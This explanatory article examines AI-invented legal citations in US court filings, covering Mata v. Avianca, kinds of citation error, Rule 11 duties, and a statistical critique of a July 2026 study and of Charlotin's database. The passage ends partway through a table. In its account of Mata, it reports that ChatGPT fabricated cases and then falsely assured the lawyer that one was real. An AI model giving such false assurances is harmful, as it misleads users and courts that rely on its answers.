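# AI-Hallucinated Citations in US Court Filings: The Rise Reported in July 2026 and the Evidence Behind It

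## What is an AI-hallucinated citation, and why does it matter in a US court?

An AI-hallucinated citation is a reference to legal authority that an AI model invented or got wrong and that someone presented to a court as real. If the cited decision does not exist, the citation is fabricated. In other cases the decision exists, but the document misnames, misquotes or misdescribes it. Hallucinated content is the wider term for false material that an AI model produces and a person presents as fact. It reaches judges through filings, which are the complaints, motions, briefs and other documents that parties submit to a court.

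Citations matter in American courts because earlier decisions are part of the law that a judge has to apply. This doctrine is called stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided". *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill, 2018) explains that lower courts are strictly bound by the decisions of higher courts in the same jurisdiction, and that the Supreme Court follows its own past decisions unless it sees a special justification for overruling one. Decisions from elsewhere may persuade a judge but are not binding. So a lawyer who wants to win a disputed point of law usually has to cite a court that has already decided it that way.

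### How a legal citation works

The best-known decision on AI-hallucinated citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). The parts of this citation are as follows.

| Part | In this citation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Mata v. Avianca* | Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca |
| Reporter citation | 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 | Volume 678 of the Federal Supplement, third series, starting at page 443 |
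| Pincite | 461 | The exact page that supports the quotation or point |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 2023 | The year of the decision |

A reporter is a series of books that collects court decisions in date order. *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (Dingledy, 2024) lists the standard abbreviations: "F. Supp. 3d" for federal trial courts, "F.3d" for federal courts of appeals, and "U.S." for the Supreme Court. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers cite those by a database number, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where "WL" stands for the subscription service Westlaw. Besides helping a reader find the decision, the court and year indicate how much weight it has, which a guide from the Claremont Colleges Library lists among the purposes of a citation.

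Outsiders tend to overlook the pincite, the part of a citation that gives the exact page. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite page 461 of *Mata* for the phrase "an abuse of the adversary system". That is the page in the printed volume, but in the judge's original order the phrase is on page 24. A reader with only the court's copy can therefore confirm the quotation but not the page number.

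A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations follow such a regular pattern that it can produce one with plausible party names, volume and page numbers without consulting any record of real decisions. The citation has the right form even if the case does not exist.

### Five kinds of error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors into five kinds and illustrates each with an example from a real filing. Searching for the citation in a database immediately reveals two of the five.

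One kind of hallucinated citation is to a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, before a federal court in Nevada in 2025, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", but there is no such decision. The other kind combines the name of one case with the reporter citation of another. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, before a federal court in Pennsylvania, also in 2025, the plaintiff's attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.* as a Pennsylvania appeals decision at 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York.

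The remaining three kinds involve real decisions that anyone with the right database can find, so exposing the error requires the text of the opinion. The mildest is the wrong pincite, where the case is right but the cited page does not support the point. The paper's example from a real filing, *SASC, LLC v. School Supply Connection* (Ohio, 2024), does not quite fit this definition. The attorney gave no pincite at all, and the court warned that it would disregard citations to cases without one. An example the researchers constructed for their tests fits more closely. They changed "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511", an error that nobody could spot without the numbered pages.

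Some hallucinated citations misquote real decisions. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (Colorado, 2025), the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* as saying that courts have "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith ...". Those words are not in the decision, but *Chambers* is a leading case on judges' inherent power to punish bad faith, so the quotation sounds right even to a reader who knows the case.

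Liu and colleagues think the last kind, misrepresentation of what a case held, is the most likely to distort a lawsuit's outcome. The defendant's attorney in *Jakes v. Youngblood* (Pennsylvania, 2025) cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real state appeals decision with a correct reporter citation, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The opinion doesn't address that subject. A busy checker who looked up the citation would have found a real case under the right name and might well have stopped there.

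The categories overlap, since a single citation can have both the wrong name and a false quotation. They also don't cover every error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds citing a real case that a later court has overturned. Finding this error requires a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated earlier ones.

The type of error in a citation does not show what caused it. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker over appellate briefs written before chatbots, they found more than ten human errors. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659, but the correct volume is 276. They also mention a made-up citation that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009. Invented authorities were rare before AI, but they did exist, so calling a citation AI-hallucinated is a claim about where it came from as well as whether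 it is correct.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims against international airlines. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. District Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in unusual detail in a 34-page sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*.

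Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had always practised in state court, and his firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue the point, and its answer cited no cases. When he asked for cases, with prompts such as "show me more cases", ChatGPT generated them. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing of 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the decisions it cited.

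Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases and listed seven of them. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April, the two lawyers submitted more ChatGPT output. One supposed opinion, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, opens with Susan Varghese suing over a death and continues with Anish Varghese complaining that overbooking made him miss a flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

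*Varghese* also shows why a lookup has to compare names as well as numbers. Its reporter citation, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to a page within a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, so checking only that the volume and page exist would not expose the fake. Its docket number belongs to a third case. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that had supposedly issued *Varghese*, confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

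The lawyers in *Mata* eventually admitted that six of the decisions they had cited were invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions on hallucinated content, lists ten fabricated decisions in the case, along with one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The text of *Varghese* cites four more decisions that do not exist under any name, which would account for the difference.

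The lawyers' conduct after others had raised doubts turned an embarrassing mistake into a finding of bad faith. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not tell the court. He testified that he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and got the reply that it was real and available on Westlaw. LoDuca won extra time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. The first admission came on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, the penalties that a court imposes for misconduct.

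In that court's circuit, a judge who starts sanctions proceedings on their own initiative has to find subjective bad faith, which is more than carelessness. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," Castel wrote of Schwartz. But Schwartz had known facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist, and had avoided finding out. LoDuca had signed the first filing without any inquiry, then sworn to a second document he knew nothing about. On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

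The fine was modest, and judges have since imposed heavier penalties. *Mata* is weaker authority than its fame suggests for the idea that a fabricated citation alone justifies a fine, because Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. Charlotin lists four earlier cases, from Brazil, Australia, England and Maine. In the Maine case, eight days before Castel's order, a court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer and ordered that person to pay the other side's fees. *Mata* was the case that drew wide publicity, and appeals courts have quoted it since.

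### Who is supposed to check a filing

The duty falls first on whoever signs the filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, among other things, that "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" they believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law. The duty continues after filing because the rule also covers "later advocating" a paper, and Mata's lawyers never withdrew theirs. If the opponent is the one who asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the filer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that the court need only find that the filer acted unreasonably. States have their own rules, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* follows the federal text almost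 word for word.

Rule 11 does not expressly require that cited cases exist. That leaves some doubt about whether a fabricated citation violates the rule when the point of law is correct, because existing law supports the argument itself. Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the federal rules committee in May to close this gap. *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* proposes adding a certification that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit acted on its own in November with a rule that requires human review of any filing that uses AI, as Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

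When the signer does not check the citations, that work falls to people who never vouched for the document. The opponent has the strongest motive to do it, and in *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers caught the problem. The judge and the judge's law clerks, assistants who review filings and verify their legal arguments, come next. Liu and colleagues cite several decisions in which courts describe opponents, clerks and judges as badly placed to do this. Even the lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired for the sanctions hearing listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, and had to correct it.

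Rule 11 applies equally to an "unrepresented party", or pro se litigant, who goes to court without a lawyer. Pro se litigants make the same certification as a lawyer when they sign, but they usually have no subscription to a commercial legal database and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They can still do the most basic check, looking up a reporter citation, for free on CourtListener or Google Scholar. Schwartz testified that he knew free sites like these existed. Other checks are harder, because the official page numbers for many decisions are available only on Westlaw and its rival LexisNexis, and recognizing that a real case does not support an argument requires reading the opinion as a lawyer would.

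## What did the study reported in July 2026 find?

At the start of July 2026, the press reported on Laine AI's count of AI errors in US court filings. Laine, a Swiss company that sells software for drafting contracts, counted 25 documented cases in early 2025 and 249 in the fourth quarter of that year. Note titled its short summary of the coverage *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, which fairly reflects the coverage's tone.

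The figures come from press reports, and Laine's data source, method and definition of a documented case are unknown. These gaps matter because the meaning of several headline numbers depends on the counting method.

### Who made the study

Laine was founded in 2024 and is based in Geneva. It earns money from subscriptions and transaction fees, and its customers are law firms, legal service providers and consumers, according to Stanford CodeX's *Laine*, an entry in a university directory of legal technology companies. According to Legaltech Hub, another directory, users generate a draft contract with AI and can then consult an independent lawyer through the platform at the lawyer's normal hourly rate. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Lawyer (70-100%) Remote*, Laine Neural Network sought someone to draft and revise contracts under Swiss law.

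None of this is litigation in American courts. Contracts rarely cite precedent, and neither directory lists a citation checker among Laine's products, so the company has less to gain from alarming numbers than a seller of such a checker would. But it still has something to gain, because the figures came with the advice that AI is a valuable legal tool as long as someone independently verifies the output, which is close to a description of what Laine sells. That is a good reason to want to see the method, though not a reason to think the numbers are wrong.

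### The reported figures

| Subject | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Growth | 25 documented cases in early 2025, 249 in the fourth quarter, nearly as many in the first quarter of 2026 |
| State with the most cases | California, with 97 |
| Five leading states | California, New York, Texas, Florida and Illinois, with about 40% of cases between them |
| Florida | 1 case in 2024, 28 in 2025 |
| Who filed | Over 60% pro se litigants, about 37% lawyers |
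| Kind of error | Over half outright fabrication, such as cases that do not exist |
| Kind of authority | Over 80% of errors in citations to case law, the rest in statutes, regulations and the like |
| AI model | ChatGPT named most often, but no model named in most cases |
| Penalties | More than $256,000 in California, about a third of the national total |

These categories closely resemble the columns of Charlotin's database, which records the court, the type of party, the AI tool, the nature of the error and any monetary penalty. The proportions are similar too. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found that of 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved pro se litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Laine may well have taken its cases from the database, though nobody has confirmed it. If it did, the study is a summary of Charlotin's work, and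 agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

### Tenfold growth, then a flat quarter

If "early 2025" means the first quarter, the number of cases rose tenfold in three quarters, from 25 to 249. At a steady rate, that is more than doubling every quarter. Laine counted slightly fewer than 249 cases in the first quarter of 2026, whereas growth at the same rate would have produced about 535.

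The study's figures show that the number of cases per quarter grew during 2025 and then stopped growing. Note describes the pace as having continued into 2026, which is true of the quarterly number but not of its growth. "Exploding" fits the data up to December but not the latest quarter that Laine counted.

Either the problem levelled off or the count for early 2026 was incomplete, and an incomplete count seems more likely. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases in the first quarter on federal dockets alone. At the end of May 2026, Charlotin listed 43 US decisions dated 19 to 29 May, and 19 of them came from state courts. If the first quarter had a similar mix, 220 federal cases would imply nearly 400 in all. This estimate is rough because the law library may define a case differently from Laine, but it is much higher than Laine's count.

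Recent decisions are also the easiest to miss. Charlotin calls the database a work in progress, and many entries credit an outside contributor who spotted the decision. A March ruling that nobody had sent in by June would not appear in a study published in July.

The low starting figure is also suspect. Charlotin began the database in April 2025, so if Laine relied on it, someone had to find every decision from the first quarter of that year after the fact. Any missed decisions would make the later growth look steeper than it was. A tenfold rise is too large for missed decisions to explain entirely, but the figure should be treated as a rough estimate.

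Charlotin dates each entry by the court's decision, and Laine may have done the same. In *Mata v. Avianca*, almost four months passed between the filing with the fabricated citations and the sanctions order. If Laine did use decision dates, the 249 cases in the fourth quarter would include many documents written in the summer or earlier.

### Are the leading states hotspots?

California had the most cases, and five states had about 40% of them. This may be because more people live in those states, or because lawyers and litigants there use AI more or use it more carelessly. The population explanation is easy to check against the Census Bureau's estimates for July 2024.

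| State | Population | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| California | 39.4 million | 11.6% |
| Texas | 31.3 million | 9.2% |
| Florida | 23.4 million | 6.9% |
| New York | 19.9 million | 5.8% |
| Illinois | 12.7 million | 3.7% |
| All five | 126.7 million | 37.2% |

These five states have about 40% of the AI errors and 37% of the country's population. Four of them are the country's most populous states, and Illinois is the sixth most populous.

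Converting the difference of three percentage points into a number of cases requires a national total, which the reported figures do not include. Early 2025, the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 add up to about 520 cases. If the other two quarters each had between 25 and 249 cases, the total from January 2025 to March 2026 was between roughly 570 and 1,020. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), an NPR report from April, gives a figure near the middle of that range, about 800 US cases in Charlotin's database.

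With 800 cases, 40% is 320, while the five large states' share of the population predicts 298. The excess is 22 cases, before allowing for the rounding in "about 40%". Some excess would appear even if every state had the same underlying rate, because the five states were selected for having the most cases, which favours states whose counts were high by chance.

California's share of the cases is also close to its share of the population. Its 97 cases would be about 12% of 800, and it has 11.6% of the population. It had about 2.5 cases per million people, compared with 2.4 nationally.

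Comparing states by their number of lawsuits, or better, their number of filings, would be fairer than comparing them by population, because states with a lot of commercial litigation, such as New York, have more lawsuits relative to their population. There could still be a real difference in AI use, but the 40% share is not evidence of it.

Florida's seemingly more dramatic rise, from 1 case to 28, depends heavily on the small starting figure. One more decision in 2024 would have cut the increase from 28-fold to 14-fold. Counts were small everywhere that year. Charlotin lists 19 US decisions between early July and late November 2024, none from a Florida court.

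Cases were also rising fast in the rest of the country. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. If lawyers made up 37% of cases in 2025, as in Laine's figures overall, those 207 entries would imply about 560 US cases that year. Florida had the most striking growth figure in the study, but its 28 cases would be 5% of that total, so it probably had fewer cases than its 6.9% share of the population would predict.

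Counts this small can also jump for reasons unrelated to how people use AI. On 27 May 2026, one Florida appeals court, the Fourth District, issued three decisions that are now in Charlotin's database, all reported by the same contributor. A state's total can change within a day if a court starts pointing out false citations or a volunteer starts reading that court's opinions.

### What "over half" is half of

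The figures on types of error are plausible, but they depend on whether one counts decisions or individual errors. A single filing can contain an invented case, a false quotation and a real case that does not support the argument, so the two methods will give different percentages.

In the 43 US decisions from late May 2026, the share of fabrications depends on whether one counts decisions or errors. Charlotin records at least one fabrication in 35 of the decisions, or 81%. The 43 decisions contain 109 separately listed errors, of which 59, or 54%, are fabrications and the other 50 are false quotations and misrepresented authorities. Laine's "over half" looks like a count of errors, and if so, the share of cases with at least one invented authority would be considerably higher. If Laine counted decisions and put each one in a single category, the figure would measure something different from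 both percentages.

In the May decisions, a reader who checked only whether the cited cases exist could have missed nearly half of the errors, but would still have found a problem in most of the filings.

The concentration of errors in case law depends less on method. Of the same 109 errors, 104 (95%) concern case law, which is consistent with Laine's "over 80%". American legal argument relies on precedent, so most citations in a brief are to cases. The 95% figure therefore can't show whether AI models are worse at citing cases than statutes. That would also require knowing how many correct citations to each the same filings contained.

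ChatGPT's lead rests on a small minority of cases. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that only 117 name a tool and about 57, or one in ten, mention ChatGPT or a GPT model. Where no tool is named, the court usually inferred that the party had used AI or did not establish which product it was. ChatGPT is also the best-known product and probably the most widely used, so being named most often does not mean it is the most error-prone.

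The split between pro se litigants and lawyers is the most reliable of the breakdowns, since courts nearly always record whether a party has a lawyer. The percentages alone do not show why people without lawyers account for most of the cases.

### Penalties and very small numbers

If California's $256,000 is about a third of the national total, courts nationwide had imposed roughly $770,000. California's total averages about $2,600 per case, but hardly any case is close to that average. Many of these decisions end in a warning and cost the filer nothing, while a few cost tens of thousands of dollars.

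A single fee award can substantially change a state's total. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that a federal judge in Los Angeles ordered a plaintiff to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees, an amount equal to about a quarter of the California total. The law firm Arnold & Porter had asked for more than $210,000. Assuming that Laine included the case, granting the full request would have raised California's penalties to about $400,000 without any additional AI errors.

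That money was only partly a penalty for hallucinated content. The judge also objected to duplicative motions and called the litigation "bad faith". Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that hallucinations are often "only one factor amongst many" when courts decide on sanctions. The total monetary sanctions in such cases therefore overstate the amount courts impose for false citations.

Other states have had single orders of this size. Michigan Public reports one of $109,700 in Oregon, and UIC Law Library mentions a Florida case that ended with more than $85,000 in legal fees. Together with the California award, these orders exceed $260,000, which is more than Laine's figure for all of California. The typical penalty is much smaller. By Vaquill's count, the median is $3,000 among US entries that involve a lawyer and have a dollar amount, and only 158 of 587 entries have one above a dollar.

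Comparing how often each state's courts impose severe penalties prevents one enormous award from distorting the results, but most states have very few cases. Cronkite News (2025) reported 324 US cases in October 2025, with only six or seven in each of the individual jurisdictions that had the most. If cases were distributed by population, Wyoming would have one or two out of 800.

If one case in five ended in a severe penalty everywhere in the country, a state with three cases would have about a 10% chance of at least two severe penalties, a rate of 67% or more. Among twenty such states, about two would reach that rate by chance. California would need 65 severe penalties in its 97 cases to match it, which is practically impossible if the underlying rate is one in five. A ranking by percentage will therefore tend to put states with few cases at the top, and usually at the bottom too, regardless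 of how strict their judges are.

Which penalties count as severe is also a choice, because some that involve no money may hurt a lawyer more than a fine. In the Arizona case that Cronkite News describes, a federal judge revoked an out-of-state lawyer's permission to appear in her courtroom and had the clerk notify the lawyer's home bar.

The late May decisions show how misleading a state percentage can be. All three from Oklahoma had serious consequences: a public reprimand, a recommendation of sanctions, and a monetary penalty with a referral to the bar. None of the four from New York went beyond a warning or an order to explain. The rate of serious consequences was therefore 100% in Oklahoma and zero in New York, but all three Oklahoma filers were lawyers, while three of the four New York filers had no lawyer.

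## Do other counts show the same rise, and has it continued?

Other counts confirm that documented cases rose steeply in 2025. The rise continued much more slowly into early 2026 and then stopped. By November 2026, the number of new cases seemed to be falling. Much of the evidence comes from Damien Charlotin's database, so it depends on how he compiles it.

### What goes into the Charlotin database

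Charlotin teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he was discussing the limits of language models in law in April 2025 when he realized that there was little data on hallucinations. He started the list to find out whether they were a real issue, and how large. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Many of the referrals come from lawyers. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* quotes a November 2025 press report that these lawyers set up LexisNexis notifications for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases".

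A decision qualifies if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and describes this as a judgment call. In one such case from May 2026, lawyers told the Supreme Court of India that a tribunal had relied on judgments that did not exist, and the court ordered an affidavit listing the disputed citations. The entry is labeled "Alleged AI Use".

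The word "implies" also leaves room for judgment. In *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, a November 2025 federal case in Tennessee, the defendant complained that the plaintiff's filings cited nonexistent cases. The court noted this, imposed no sanction and dismissed the lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. Charlotin lists the case without the special label.

Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the outcome and any monetary penalty. It also lists the kind of error (fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or outdated) and what the party was citing, such as a case, a statute or a scholarly work. The party is sometimes a judge, a prosecutor or an expert witness. Many outcomes are only warnings, so there are fewer sanctions than entries. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed a professional sanction.

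The entries seem fairly accurate. In October 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, read the court orders behind 117 US entries listed under lawyers and other legal staff. She dropped three, two because the filer had no lawyer and one because it was a duplicate. Charlotin has a commercial interest, since he developed an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, from the database. But he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

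### The worldwide total

A running total can only go up, so the useful figure is the number of cases that Charlotin added per day between two dates.

| Date | Worldwide total | Added since the previous date | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | – | – |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 9 November 2025 | 509 | 297 | 2.6 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 203 | 4.1 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 743 | 5.3 |
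| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 90 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 639 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 150 | 3.4 |

The totals for June and July 2025 and for 17 May 2026 are those Charlotin displayed at the time, and Vaquill noted the October 2026 total. The others come from Slashdot, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Robert. The daily rates are approximate because an article may quote a total that is several days old. If Robert's figure was a week old, for example, the last rate would be about 4.1 instead of 3.4.

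The pace roughly tripled between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then levelled off. Charlotin added 729 cases in the 146 days from 17 May to 10 October, or five a day, and the rate was the same at the start of that period as over the rest of it.

Charlotin's public statements show a similar pattern. He told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. In early April 2026, he told NPR that the rate was still increasing. By late May, he was describing a plateau of "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter" in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. He said growth had looked exponential as recently as the previous autumn.

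However, Charlotin can add a case months after the court's decision. The figures he gave Robert for 2026 were 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But the database had only 712 cases on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 decisions from 2025 or before after that date, increasing the count for those years by about a third.

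Some of the fast growth in early 2026 therefore came from catching up on a backlog. If all 230 of those decisions were added by 17 May, they would make up almost a third of the 743 cases added in that period.

### US cases by year

In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) counted the database's US entries by year. Vaquill did the same for the entries that involve a lawyer.

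| Year | All US entries (Langham) | US entries involving a lawyer (Vaquill) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by 27 July | 361 by 12 October |

Langham also counted the lawyers' cases and found 208 for 2025, one more than Vaquill found eleven weeks later. The near match suggests that by the second half of 2026, Charlotin was adding few lawyers' cases from 2025.

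If the rate up to 12 October held for the rest of the year, 2026 would end with about 460 cases involving lawyers, a little over twice the number in 2025, after a fifteenfold increase the year before. The projection is probably too high if the autumn slowdown is real, and too low if many summer decisions are still missing.

Annual totals exaggerate how much changed during 2026, because 2025 began with very few cases and ended with many. Most of the increase from one year to the next had already happened by December 2025. Langham's 668 cases up to 27 July amount to 3.2 a day, compared with 2.7 a day for the 249 cases that Laine AI counted in the last quarter of 2025. Langham nevertheless writes of "rapid acceleration" and expects the sharp rise to continue.

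### How other counts compare with Laine's curve

Langham's total of 524 cases for 2025 fits Laine's figures well. Laine counted 25 cases in early 2025 and 249 in the fourth quarter, which leaves 250 for the two quarters in between, about what a steep climb would produce. This is weak confirmation because Laine may have used the same database.

The University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) Law Library counts only federal cases, including those with misquotations and misrepresentations as well as fabrications. It found 367 in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter count is about 2.4 times the quarterly average for 2025, though the annual total doesn't show how cases were spread over that year.

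This federal count agrees closely with Charlotin's. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 720 (68%) of his 1,058 US entries at the start of June were federal. Applying that share to Langham's 524 cases gives about 357 federal cases for 2025, ten fewer than the Chicago library found.

Both counts suggest that Laine's figure of slightly under 249 US cases for the first quarter of 2026 was too low. If 68% of cases are federal, the Chicago library's 220 federal cases imply about 320 in all, which is fewer than the nearly 400 estimated from the late May decisions but still well above Laine's figure. Charlotin's figures give a similar result. Subtracting Langham's 572 pre-2026 cases from Charlotin's 1,492 US entries in October leaves 920, about three quarters of the worldwide entries dated 2026 at that point. Applying that share to the 462 cases worldwide in the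 first quarter gives just under 350 US cases.

The number of US cases seems to have risen by 30 to 40% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, or somewhat less if the earlier quarter's figure has also grown since. That is still much slower growth than in 2025, when the number more than doubled every quarter, according to Laine's figures.

Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating*, an October 2025 analysis of court opinions and other judicial orders, found a sevenfold increase during 2025 in cases where lawyers and pro se litigants were caught misusing generative AI. This may not be comparable with Laine's tenfold increase, which was between the beginning and the end of the year. If Bloomberg Law compared 2025 up to October with all of 2024, its result is close to the increase in Charlotin's database. Cronkite News reported 324 US cases there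 in October 2025. Subtracting the 48 from 2023 and 2024 in Langham's table leaves 276 for 2025, or 7.5 times the 37 cases in 2024.

The best check on the size of the database comes from the notices that the two big legal publishers, Westlaw and Lexis, put at the top of any decision that discusses citations they cannot verify. They also remove the links from those citations. They began doing this after *Mata v. Avianca*. Both services had at first copied the full text of the invented *Varghese* opinion from the judge's appendix, with links to other fake cases. On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library counted the decisions with such a notice.

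| Source | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

For federal courts, the publishers' counts are within about 10% of Charlotin's. The gap is much wider for state courts, where Westlaw has fewer than half as many cases as Charlotin. Publishers don't need to add a notice when a judge mentions false citations without repeating them, which may explain part of the difference. Neither publisher's count suggests that Charlotin has greatly inflated the number, but both are totals on a single day, so they cannot confirm when the rise happened.

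The sources also overlap somewhat. Charlotin's entry for *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, a Tennessee case from November 2025, quotes an editor's note of this kind, so he or his contributors probably find some cases by searching for these notes.

Overlap is a bigger problem with the Princeton collection. Liu and colleagues have identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations by combining their own search with other tracking efforts, so their total does not independently confirm those other counts. They count filings rather than decisions, and several filings can lead to one decision. They write that fabricated citations are appearing "at an accelerating rate", and their graph shows the cumulative number of cases rising for both lawyers and pro se litigants. But a cumulative total keeps rising even when fewer new cases appear each month, so the graph is compatible with a plateau as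 well as with Laine's curve.

### Has the number begun to fall?

Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 and then 376, a decline he attributes mostly to better AI models and tools. However, the decline up to September could be due to late additions, because later quarters have had less time to gain them. He published his estimate of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter on 22 May, about seven weeks after the first quarter ended. Six months later, the figure for that quarter was 462. If the estimate was based on the first quarter, late additions had raised that quarter's count by 16% to 32%.

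Robert's article appeared at almost the same distance from the end of the third quarter. The same growth would raise that quarter's 376 cases to between 434 and 496, at least as many as in the second quarter. Charlotin's estimate was rough, so this calculation is too, but it is enough to make the third-quarter decline doubtful.

The drop in the fourth quarter is harder to explain by late additions. By 23 November, 54 days into the quarter, the database had 117 cases from it, or 2.2 a day, compared with 4.1 a day in the third quarter. Late additions would have to increase the 117 by almost 90% to match that pace. That is possible, because the most recent weeks are always the least complete, but it is far more than the first quarter seems to have gained.

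Charlotin was adding five cases a day until 10 October, and has added between three and four a day since. This slowdown supports a real decline, and the pace of additions does not have the same bias, because an old decision still counts on the day Charlotin adds it. At least 33 of the 150 cases added since 10 October were decisions from before October, so the pace for new decisions was even slower.

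There is no sign of a decline in the UK yet. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed UK cases. Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list reached 100 cases on 28 October 2026, up from 76 on 3 September. These numbers are small, and Charlotin has a stricter rule than Lee for including suspected cases.

The American figures may also have declined because Charlotin has less time to count cases. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six a day, he told Bloomberg Government that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". If he or his contributors have been searching less since the summer, both the quarterly figures and the pace of additions would fall even if courts were finding as many false citations as before. A new count of the Westlaw and Lexis notices would help settle this, because the publishers'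 editors add those regardless of his workload.

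## How common are these filings, and what can a count of decisions tell us?

Several things have to happen before a case appears in the Charlotin database. Someone files a document that AI helped to draft, the document contains a false citation, a court notices and writes about it, and a tracker finds the decision. The expected number of documented cases in any period is therefore a product of five numbers:

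documented cases = F × a × e × n × r

Here F is the number of filings, a is the share drafted with AI, and e is the share of those that contain a false citation. The chance that a court notices the false citation and mentions it in a decision is n, and the chance that a tracker records the decision is r. Only e is the error rate of AI drafting, and nobody has measured it directly.

The count is the product of the five numbers, so moderate changes in several of them can together produce a huge change in it. The figures in this example are invented.

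| Link in the chain | First quarter | Fourth quarter | Change |
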